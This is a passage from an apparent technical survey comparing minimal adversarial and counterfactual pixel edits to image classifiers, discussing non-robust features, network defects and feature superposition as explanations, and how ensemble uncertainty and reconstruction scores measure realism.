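Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's MNIST tree had a test error of 5.2 per cent. They edited 20 test images of each digit, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The mean squared L2 distance was 0.63, less than the distance of 1 from erasing one fully white pixel. The mean L1 distance was 2.85, less than the distance from erasing three. They could barely tell either kind of edited image from the original. The L1 edits changed a few pixels by a lot and the L2 edits changed most pixels slightly, as in the linear example. The affected pixels lay in arbitrary places.

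No smaller edits exist, so a poor optimiser cannot explain these results. The linear example helps explain them because, when a single split separates an image from the target leaf, the smallest L2 edit is again a multiple of that split's weights, apart from the effect of clipping. The solutions also lie exactly on the edge of the leaf's region, and moving further inside would require a larger edit.

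Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada then tried to make the edits more coherent by changing the distance. They used a quadratic cost,

$$E(\delta) = \sum_{d,e} q_{de}\,\delta_d\,\delta_e,$$

with $q_{dd} = 1$ for every pixel, $q_{de} = -\tfrac14$ for pixels directly above, below or beside each other, and zero otherwise. Changing four isolated pixels by 1 costs 4 under this formula, but changing a two-by-two block by 1 costs only 2. Moving neighbours in opposite directions costs extra, which discourages speckle. They also limited the search to adding ink or to erasing it. The changes now fell in clear local groups of pixels, but the images still looked like the original digits. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada classed all of these results as adversarial examples.

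When the search covered only real training and test images that the tree assigned to the target class, the closest one was clearly recognisable as the target digit. But the mean squared L2 distance from the original was 53.50, compared with 0.63 for the unrestricted search, or about nine times as far in ordinary L2 distance. A search for the smallest edit rejects such an image because it is so far from the original, however convincing it looks.

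Their other tests show how much the small edits depend on being free to change any pixel. Freezing the 69 pixels that are black in every training image left the mean distance at 0.63, but freezing 200 more, chosen at random, raised it to 9.28. They also edited images for a conventional tree, in which each split tests a single pixel. The mean squared L2 distance was 0.04, so nudging one or two pixels past a threshold was usually enough. Within any one leaf, L1 and L2 lead to the same edit, because each pixel only has to move to the nearest value in the leaf's range. The choice of distance affects the edit much more when the classifier adds up many pixels.

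An oblique tree is a much simpler and less accurate classifier than a modern network, but exact searches also exist for small networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes one that uses a verification program to check whether any image within a given distance changes the network's answer. The search shrinks that distance until no such image remains. This is slow and does not scale to large networks, although later versions are faster. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the approach to ten MNIST images and all nine wrong labels for each, starting from the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) used mixed-integer programming to find the closest counterfactuals for networks that make decisions such as loan approvals,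 taking about as long as gradient methods.

Exact methods like these can only shrink an edit that gradient descent has found. If that edit is already a faint speckle, a better optimiser will return an image at least as close to the original, not one with a new stroke.

### Turning every test digit into a 4

In *CounteRGAN* (2021, first released in 2020), Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with three other methods on a much larger set of images. They ran Alibi's code on all 10,000 MNIST test images with 4 as the target. The classifier was a convolutional network with 98.6 per cent accuracy.

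One of the other methods was Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search, which also pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class. Another was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. CounteRGAN, the paper's own method, trains a generator to draw only the change, which it then adds to the original image.

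To measure realism, Nemirovsky and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and recorded its error in reconstructing each edited digit. The mean error was 3.89 for real test images and 11.99 for random noise.

| Method | Mean rise in probability of 4 | Redrawing error | L1 distance | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.83 | 4.56 | 20.6 | 4.1 s |
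| Prototype search | 0.43 | 4.58 | 54.2 | 5.4 s |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152.0 | 0.013 s |
| CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79.5 | 0.013 s |

About a tenth of the test images were already 4s, so the largest possible average rise was about 0.9. Plain gradient descent came closest to that limit and made by far the smallest changes, so it was the best of the four methods by its own objective. But Nemirovsky and colleagues found that its edits to a 7 and a 9 were subtle and highly unrealistic, and that they resembled adversarial attacks. CounteRGAN turned the same two digits into convincing 4s, though its average L1 distance was almost four times that of gradient descent.

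The redrawing errors are weaker evidence than the pictures. A faintly edited 9 is still a fairly normal picture of a 9, so an autoencoder can redraw it easily. All four methods scored much closer to real digits than to noise. Plain gradient descent scored slightly better than the prototype search, although Nemirovsky and colleagues preferred the prototype search's pictures. The ordinary GAN scored better than both, although it drew practically the same 4 whatever the input.

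The average L1 distance for gradient descent, 20.6, is also much larger than the 2.85 that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found for their tree. Some of the gap may arise because the classifiers differ, and because the tree's edits stop exactly at the boundary while Alibi's target probability is close to 1. Gradient descent may also have missed smaller edits. Gradient quality affected whether the search succeeded. When Alibi estimated gradients from the network's outputs alone, the average rise in probability fell from 0.83 to 0.45 and the time per image doubled.

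In another early comparison, *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (2020) shows some MNIST edits for which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's search worked and others that people could not easily interpret. The paper's own method changes blocks of four by four pixels and penalises abrupt differences between neighbours, which makes scattered speckle less likely.

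### Later searches and other distances

Later studies found similar problems. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) ran a plain pixel search with an L1 distance for up to 500 steps, aiming for a target-class probability of at least 0.99. Their network had gone through adversarial training, which usually makes pixel edits look better, but many of several dozen attempts still failed to give a convincing result. In the example they show, the search was meant to turn a 5 into a 1 but produced a noisy image that didn't resemble any digit. Penalizing distance more heavily didn't help, because the search no longer reached the target class when the penalty weight λ exceeded 0.001.

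*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for editing digits on the pairs 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 6, using a ResNet-18 network with 99 per cent accuracy. One method was projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to a permitted region whenever a step goes outside it. It always reached the target class, but it covered the digits in visible noise and changed the pixels more in total than any other method. Chowdhury and colleagues then blurred the edited images to destroy fine adversarial patterns, and the network still gave the target label to 74 per cent of them.

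Chowdhury and colleagues also found that penalizing distance from the original image can produce adversarial examples even without a search over individual pixels. They trained a generator to turn the classifier's internal features into pictures. When they included a standard distance penalty, the generator began to add imperceptible noise that changed the label but left the digit looking the same. They replaced the penalty with one that compares distances in pixel space with distances in the classifier's feature space.

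*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) attributes the problem mostly to the gradient instead. It describes the raw gradients of ordinary classifiers as noisy and poorly aligned with meaningful features, and takes its gradients from a specially trained copy of the classifier. Noisy gradients may well worsen the problem in deep networks, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient in the linear example is exact and the same everywhere, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method for trees does not use gradients.

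Changing the distance can make pixel edits much tidier. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, added a penalty that depends on which pixels change together:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}\,\sigma(|\delta_i|)\,\sigma(|\delta_j|).$$

The function σ is zero for an unchanged pixel and rises quickly towards 1 as the change grows, so the sum is roughly the number of pairs of changed pixels. The weight $W_{ij}$ makes some pairs add less to the penalty than others. In a test on digits of 8 by 8 pixels, pairs whose brightness was strongly correlated in the training data added little. Typical edits in that test changed an average of 55.3 of the 64 pixels with an L2 penalty, 29.8 with a simple penalty on the number of changed pixels, and 2.7 with the paired penalty.

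On MNIST, Kuriabov and colleagues weighted the penalty on each pair of pixels by the distance between them, from about 0.12 for adjacent pixels to about 0.96 for pixels five apart. They also undid any change too small to see, as long as the edited image kept its new label. In their five examples, the edits were compact and lay on or near the strokes instead of in the black background. The penalty favours compactness but does not refer to strokes, so the position of the edits may indicate something about what the network responds to. But the method also discards faint changes that the network may have been using, as the L1 edit does in the linear example.

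Kuriabov and colleagues also had an easier task than turning a clear 9 into a 4, because they started from images that the network had misclassified and edited them towards their correct labels. A misclassified 4 already looks more or less like a 4, so a small repair to a stroke may be enough to correct the network's answer. A well-written 9 needs a much larger change before people see a 4, though a faint change may be enough for the network to classify it as one.

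## What an adversarial direction contains: predictive patterns, defects or interference

In the linear example, small weights on 774 background pixels produced most of the effect of the smallest edit. Whether such an edit shows something the classifier has learned depends on how those weights arose. They may respond to a pattern that real 4s have and real 9s lack. They may be an accident of training in one network. Or the network may store more features than it has dimensions, so that slight changes to many unrelated features together cause it to misclassify the image as a 4. There is evidence for all three explanations, mostly from small colour photographs rather than digits.

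### Faint patterns that predict the class

Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one that correlates with the class label but loses that correlation under the worst permitted perturbation.

For a linear feature, which multiplies the pixels by fixed weights *a* and adds up the results, a simple formula connects the two properties. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits robust usefulness into the feature's ordinary usefulness and a penalty. For perturbations with an L2 length of up to ε,

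$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over real images. Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.4 and weights of length 1. One measures a stroke, and its sum varies widely between digits, with a standard deviation of 2. The other measures a faint background pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.1 costs the stroke feature 0.05 and the background feature 0.5. The stroke feature keeps a robust usefulness of 0.35, while the background feature drops to −0.1 and now points to the wrong class.

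Goh looked for useful but non-robust features in photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Among the basic patterns that make up the images, the fine-grained ones were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single pattern stood out as the kind of feature Goh was looking for. Adding many weak, fragile patterns together did produce one. Similarly, each background pixel in the linear example has little effect, but together they outweigh the stroke.

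### Training on labels that look wrong

The existence of such features does not prove that networks use them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features pointed to the right answer. On CIFAR-10 the experiment went like this:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class on to the next.
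3. Alter the image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, so that the network assigns it to the target class. Keep the whole change within an L2 distance of 0.5.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

With digits, every training image labelled 5 under the fixed rule would be a clearly visible 4 with a faint speckle. A network that learned from the strokes would classify a clean 4 as a 5. One that learned from the speckle could classify clean 5s correctly only if real 5s contained a similar pattern.

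| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10 per cent. The 43.7 per cent result is more striking because everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong label. When Ilyas and colleagues graded the same network by the shifted labels, it scored only 16.2 per cent, so it had learned more from the speckle than from the visible objects.

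A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues made a second set of altered images with an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on these images scored 5.8 per cent on the true labels and 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones. It had no predictive speckle to learn from, so it learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels.

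They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove non-robust features from the training set. For each image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it nearly the same way as the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4 per cent accuracy on clean test images and 48.2 per cent under attacks with an L2 length of 0.25, compared with 95.3 and 4.5 per cent for ordinary training on the original images. Changing only the data made the network much harder to attack, so at least part of the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data.

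Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

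### Leaks, copies and a loose definition

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on these experiments, with replies in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. One concern was that the altered images might contain faint traces of robust features, which the new network could learn from instead.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured such traces using ten linear features that are provably robust to small perturbations. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the random-target images scored 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3. Robust features can therefore account for at least 23.5 of those 63.3 points, although guessing alone would give 10. Goh calls this a weak lower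 bound because non-linear robust features might explain more. When trained on the fixed-rule images, the same classifier scored 6.81 per cent, below chance, so there was no sign of leakage.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed rule partly to deal with this problem. They imagine a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by only 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages zero before the attack and 0.1 after it, which is a small but real clue to the label. If the rule swaps the two classes, every image labelled "cat" is a dog, and the feature still equals −0.9 after the attack. A network that learned from this feature would misclassify clean images. The fixed-rule result is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the random-target result, despite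 its lower accuracy.

Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through the labels, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the effect also occurs between different architectures, so the new network cannot be reproducing the old one's weights. It may well be copying the old network's features, as their hypothesis predicts. A network that copied those features would classify real images well only if the features worked on real images.

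The definition of a non-robust feature is looser than the experiment requires. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For a 4, the mixture might combine the gap at the top with a sensitive pattern that has nothing to do with digits. An attack could then reverse the feature by changing only that pattern. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but point out that such mixtures would not produce the fixed-rule result, because the useful part would stay in the image and the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label.

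*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the debate, reports that even the *Distill* commentators who were sceptical at first ended up replicating and extending the main finding. But Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features at all. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient may include real signs of the class. If planes usually appear against blue sky, for example, turning a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. To remove such signs, Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same task and minimised

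$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[L(f_i, x', y)\bigr].$$

The first term is low when the attacked network *f* assigns the altered image to the target class *t*. The second is low when the other networks $f_i$ still give the true label *y*. The search therefore favours changes that fool *f* but none of the other networks.

The resulting images almost always fooled the attacked network but rarely fooled a newly trained network that was not used in the search. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images, the network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

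| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the altered images, true labels | Same network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

These perturbations expose a defect in one network, because they change its answer without containing anything that helps to classify real photographs. The table also shows that the split is less clear for ordinary attacks than the original experiment suggested. With the ordinary L-infinity attack, the new network learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbation. Nakkiran used a different architecture and different attack settings, so the size of the effect evidently depends on such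 choices.

Defects can also arise from the way a network fits its training data. Nakkiran demonstrated this with a task that has no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus slight random noise, and one image in ten has the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell the two apart even after an attack changes every pixel by 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its classification of almost every test image. Stopping after a single pass through the training data gave a robust network. The later training fitted the wrong labels, which requires the network's output to change sharply between nearly identical images.

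This may matter for digit classifiers too. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues found several mislabelled images in MNIST and identified fitting wrong labels as one cause of adversarial vulnerability (*How benign is benign overfitting?*, 2020). They also found that removing those labels is not enough to make a network robust.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both of Nakkiran's demonstrations. They argue that networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer to other networks, as their own account would predict. An ordinary pixel search lacks Nakkiran's second term, so it does not avoid patterns that other networks share. Its edits therefore probably contain more predictive content than Nakkiran's, but they may also include some of the same defects.

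### Useful for labels and little else

A pattern that helps classify new images might still be too narrow to count as a real feature of the objects in them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. For comparison, they mention that a backdoor, an arbitrary mark that an attacker plants in training images, can predict a label perfectly without revealing anything about what the image shows.

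Following the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made two versions of each training set. One kept mainly the robust features and the other mainly the non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each version in four ways:

- Supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict the labels.
- Contrastive learning, in which it learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image.
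- Masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

To test the three methods that do not use labels, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each network's representation. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images, and reported the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, that lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.074 under contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

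Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training than real features. This is a good reason not to treat a speckle as a hidden sign of what makes something a truck or a 4. It is a weaker objection to using the speckle to explain a classifier, because the digit classifiers in question all learn from labels and may have learned a pattern that helps only networks trained that way.

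Li and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. A supervised network classified only 3.52 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and a contrastive one 0.23 per cent. Removing the non-robust features that researchers can identify therefore does not protect a network from these attacks, which suggests that the data do not fully explain its vulnerability.

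### Features that share dimensions

The third account concerns how the network represents features internally. Each layer turns the image into a vector *h* with a fixed number of dimensions, *d*. Many interpretability researchers assume that *h* is approximately a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of that feature in the image. If all the directions are at right angles, the network can read each feature without interference from the others. But at most *d* directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than *d* features has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

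Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of feature *j*, for directions of length 1, as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference, the sum of the contributions from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. Real images usually activate only a few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many.

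Suppose a digit classifier has a feature for the gap at the top of a 4, and the direction of this feature overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of fifty other features. An ordinary 9 might activate two of the fifty at full strength, adding 0.2 to the readout for the gap. An edit that activates all fifty at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real gap would, although the loop of the 9 is still closed. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear pixel example, but there the small contributions came from pixels instead of features.

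Stevinson and colleagues first tested this idea on an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest total. After any perturbation, they could recompute the totals to check whether the true class had changed, without asking anyone to judge an image. Their network compressed the inputs into fewer dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and then scored each class by taking the dot product of $h$ with that class's direction, $w_c^\top h$.

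To move an input from source class *s* to target class *t*, an attacker needs to raise the difference between their scores, $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e x$. For a fixed L2 budget, the best perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

When the class directions overlap, this formula also changes the evidence for classes other than the source and target. Raising the evidence for an unrelated class can help the target if that class's direction partly overlaps with the target's. Such changes would seem arbitrary to someone looking only at the input.

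Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with thirty classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty dimensions. For random directions it was zero. But the network is linear, so the formula is also the gradient of the score difference, and an attack that follows gradients should find it.

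Stevinson and colleagues ran a more telling test by removing the compression. They gave the network as many dimensions as classes, and it represented each class with a direction at right angles to the others. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial example at any perturbation size they tried. Any perturbation that changed the network's prediction also changed the true class, as if every edit that got a 9 classified as a 4 had really made it a 4. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, the network became steadily less robust.

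The same account can explain why attacks carry over between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks carried over. Strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98 per cent carried over. An attack may therefore succeed on a second network only because the two networks share the same overlaps, so its success doesn't prove that the perturbation contains a predictive pattern.

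### How much interference explains in real networks

For image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships.

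On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five, and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Some agreement is hard to avoid with two dimensions, because all ten scores then depend on the same two numbers. Stevinson and colleagues calculated these correlations from successful attacks, so attacks still worked with ten dimensions, where overlap between the class directions explained little about them. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but this test does not measure that interference.

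MNIST has only ten classes, and a digit classifier usually has far more than ten units in its last hidden layer, so the class directions don't have to overlap, though they might. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers with a 384-dimensional representation and no narrow layer, with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty rose, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

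Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained a toy model to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the model stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

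Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, on versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more of the learned directions than clean ones. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, although a single-step attack hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not alter superposition directly in ResNet-18 and so cannot say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

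In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used almost the same toy model to connect interference with non-robust features. The data had 30 strong features, labelled robust, and 70 weak ones, labelled non-robust. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity Elimadi tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. This suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features, so the model has fewer features to store and they interfere less.

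However, the design made that outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could move the input by a tenth of its average length. At a typical setting, that is roughly seven times the size of an active weak feature, enough to overwhelm any of them. The model also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so the weak features are not useful in the sense of predicting a class. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and leaves real networks to future work.

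The sequence does not always hold. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced the number when the task was hard for the size of the network, by up to 60 per cent on some ten-class tasks, but increased it when the task was easy or the network was wide. Single-layer networks with 512 units gained features even when they had to distinguish all ten MNIST digits. A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features in the same space, so the number of features alone does not determine how vulnerable it is. The estimates rely on sparse autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues advise using the estimates to compare networks, not as literal counts.

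### Three readings of a speckled 9

Suppose a faint speckle makes a classifier label a 9 as a 4. If the speckle is a predictive pattern, it is more common in real 4s than in real 9s, and the edit reveals a regularity in the data that people cannot see. If it exploits a defect, the edit reveals a flaw in one network and nothing about 4s. If it works through interference, it activates a combination of features that no real digit would activate, though each feature may be useful and some may be recognisable.

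| | Predictive pattern | Defect | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the speckle work | A regularity in real digits | Accidents in one network's weights | Overlap between stored features |
| Does it fool a second network? | Often | Rarely | If the second network has similar overlaps |
| What could a new network learn from speckled 9s labelled 4? | Something that helps with clean 4s | Nothing that helps with clean 4s | Possibly something useful, if the mixed features are useful |

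The last entry in the table follows Gorton and Lewis, who suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not test this directly.

All three readings can be partly right about the same edit. A pixel search follows the gradient, which combines everything that raises the score for 4, whatever its origin. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to separate the defects from the rest. Non-robust features are patterns in the data and superposition is a way of storing features, so a network can learn a faint but predictive pattern and store it in a direction that overlaps with others. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction is oriented relative to the directions that decide the class.

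The main experiments show that each mechanism can occur, but not how much each contributes to an ordinary edit. Their contributions are especially uncertain for digits, because the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues and by Nakkiran used photographs.

Testing the speckle on several other networks trained on the same digits would narrow the possibilities. If it fails on all of them, it probably exploits a defect or an arrangement of features peculiar to the first network. If it succeeds, the networks may share either a predictive pattern or similar overlaps between features. Training a new network on many speckled, relabelled digits would help to show whether the speckles contain anything that predicts the class of clean digits, but this would take thousands of edits, and the result would apply to the speckles as a group.

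## What a digit-like result shows, and how realism is measured

Some speckles fool one network but not others trained on the same digits. A search that has to change the predictions of many networks at once therefore has fewer faint edits to choose from. Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) built such a search in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. It adjusts pixels directly, without an image generator, yet many of its results look like digits.

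### Realistic and unambiguous edits

Schut and colleagues want an edited image to be both realistic and unambiguous. A realistic 4 looks like a normal 4, and an unambiguous 4 does not also look like a 9. An image can have one property without the other. A 4 with an almost closed top is realistic because some people write 4s that way, but readers may disagree about which digit it is. A clear 4 surrounded by stray dots is unambiguous but unrealistic.

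For a target class *y′*, they define realism as the probability of the edited image among training images of that class. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\,p(x').$$

The classifier's output estimates the first factor, the probability that the image is a 4. The second factor is how probable the image is among images of all digits. Other researchers usually train a separate model to estimate it, but Schut and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty instead.

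Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. If the training set contains nothing like an image, networks that agree about ordinary digits may disagree about that image. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes, as with a nearly closed 4, and more data would not remove it. Low epistemic uncertainty is used as a proxy for realism, and low aleatoric uncertainty as a proxy for unambiguity.

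To estimate both, Schut and colleagues train an ensemble of *M* networks, average their outputs and compute the entropy of the average:

$$\bar p(y \mid x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(y \mid x'), \qquad h(x') = -\sum_{y} \bar p(y \mid x') \log \bar p(y \mid x').$$

If every network gives an image a probability of 0.5 of being a 4 and 0.5 of being a 9, the entropy of their average prediction is about 0.69. If half the networks are certain that the image is a 4 and half that it is a 9, the average and its entropy are the same. The formula therefore penalises ambiguous and unfamiliar images alike. The entropy is zero only when all the networks are certain of the same class.

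When the average probability that the image is a 4 reaches 1, the entropy falls to zero, so the search does not need a separate term for uncertainty. Schut and colleagues minimise only the loss for the target class. Their objective has no distance term, and so no weight λ to tune, because the search procedure itself keeps the edit small.

### Changing one pixel at a time

The search adapts an adversarial attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which also changes the most influential pixel at each step. On MNIST it works like this:

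1. Start from a copy of the original digit.
2. Stop if the ensemble's average probability for the target class has reached 0.99.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to every pixel.
4. Among the pixels changed fewer than five times so far, pick the one with the largest gradient.
5. Brighten or darken that pixel by 0.2, whichever favours the target class, and keep it between 0 and 1.
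6. Return to step 2, for at most 3,920 changes (five for each of the 784 pixels).

The stopping rule is strict because the ensemble had 50 networks. When the average probability of the target class is 0.99, the 50 probabilities fall short of 1 by a total of 0.5, so no single network can give that class a probability below 0.5. This rules out edits that exploit a defect in only one network. But agreement within the ensemble is an imperfect proxy for realism, because the networks learned from the same data and may all assign high probability to the same wrong class, so a faint pattern that they all respond to can still pass.

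Schut and colleagues compared their search with JSMA and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search. They edited 100 test digits with each method and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. IM1 uses reconstruction errors to measure realism, and lower scores are better.

| Method | IM1 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| Prototype search | 1.12 | 47.7 |

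JSMA made the smallest edits, as expected of an adversarial attack. The prototype search made the largest and still scored no better than JSMA. But the test may have put the prototype search at a disadvantage, because Schut and colleagues assigned each digit a random target from a list of feasible ones, whereas the original search could settle on whichever class was easiest to reach. They acknowledge that its pictures looked less realistic in their test than in the original paper.

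They also varied the number of networks in the ensemble. IM1 generally improved up to about ten networks and then levelled off, probably because adding more no longer improved the uncertainty estimate. Adversarial training also improved IM1 but made the edits larger.

The resulting digits have rough strokes because the search changes isolated pixels in steps and doesn't account for handwriting style. Schut and colleagues consider this acceptable because the larger changes make sense. To turn a 4 into a 9, the search added a white stroke. To turn a 0 into a 3, it drew a stroke across the middle and erased parts of the sides.

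The classifiers must account for much of the difference between these strokes and the adversarial-looking 7 that Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues produced from a 9. The same greedy search produced both, but for the 7 it was applied to a single network without adversarial training.

### What the reconstruction scores reward

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced IM1 because an autoencoder trained on all digits accepts a speckled 5 as a fairly normal 5, even when the classifier labels it a 3. IM1 uses separate autoencoders for the target class *t* and the source class *s*:

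$$\text{IM1}(x') = \frac{\|x' - AE_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x' - AE_s(x')\|_2^2 + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is below 1 if the autoencoder that has seen only 3s redraws the image better than the one that has seen only 5s. The unconvincing 3 scored 1.81, and a more convincing edit, a 6, scored 1.04. Over 1,500 edits per method, adding the pull towards a typical target digit to a plain pixel search lowered the average from 1.56 to 1.16.

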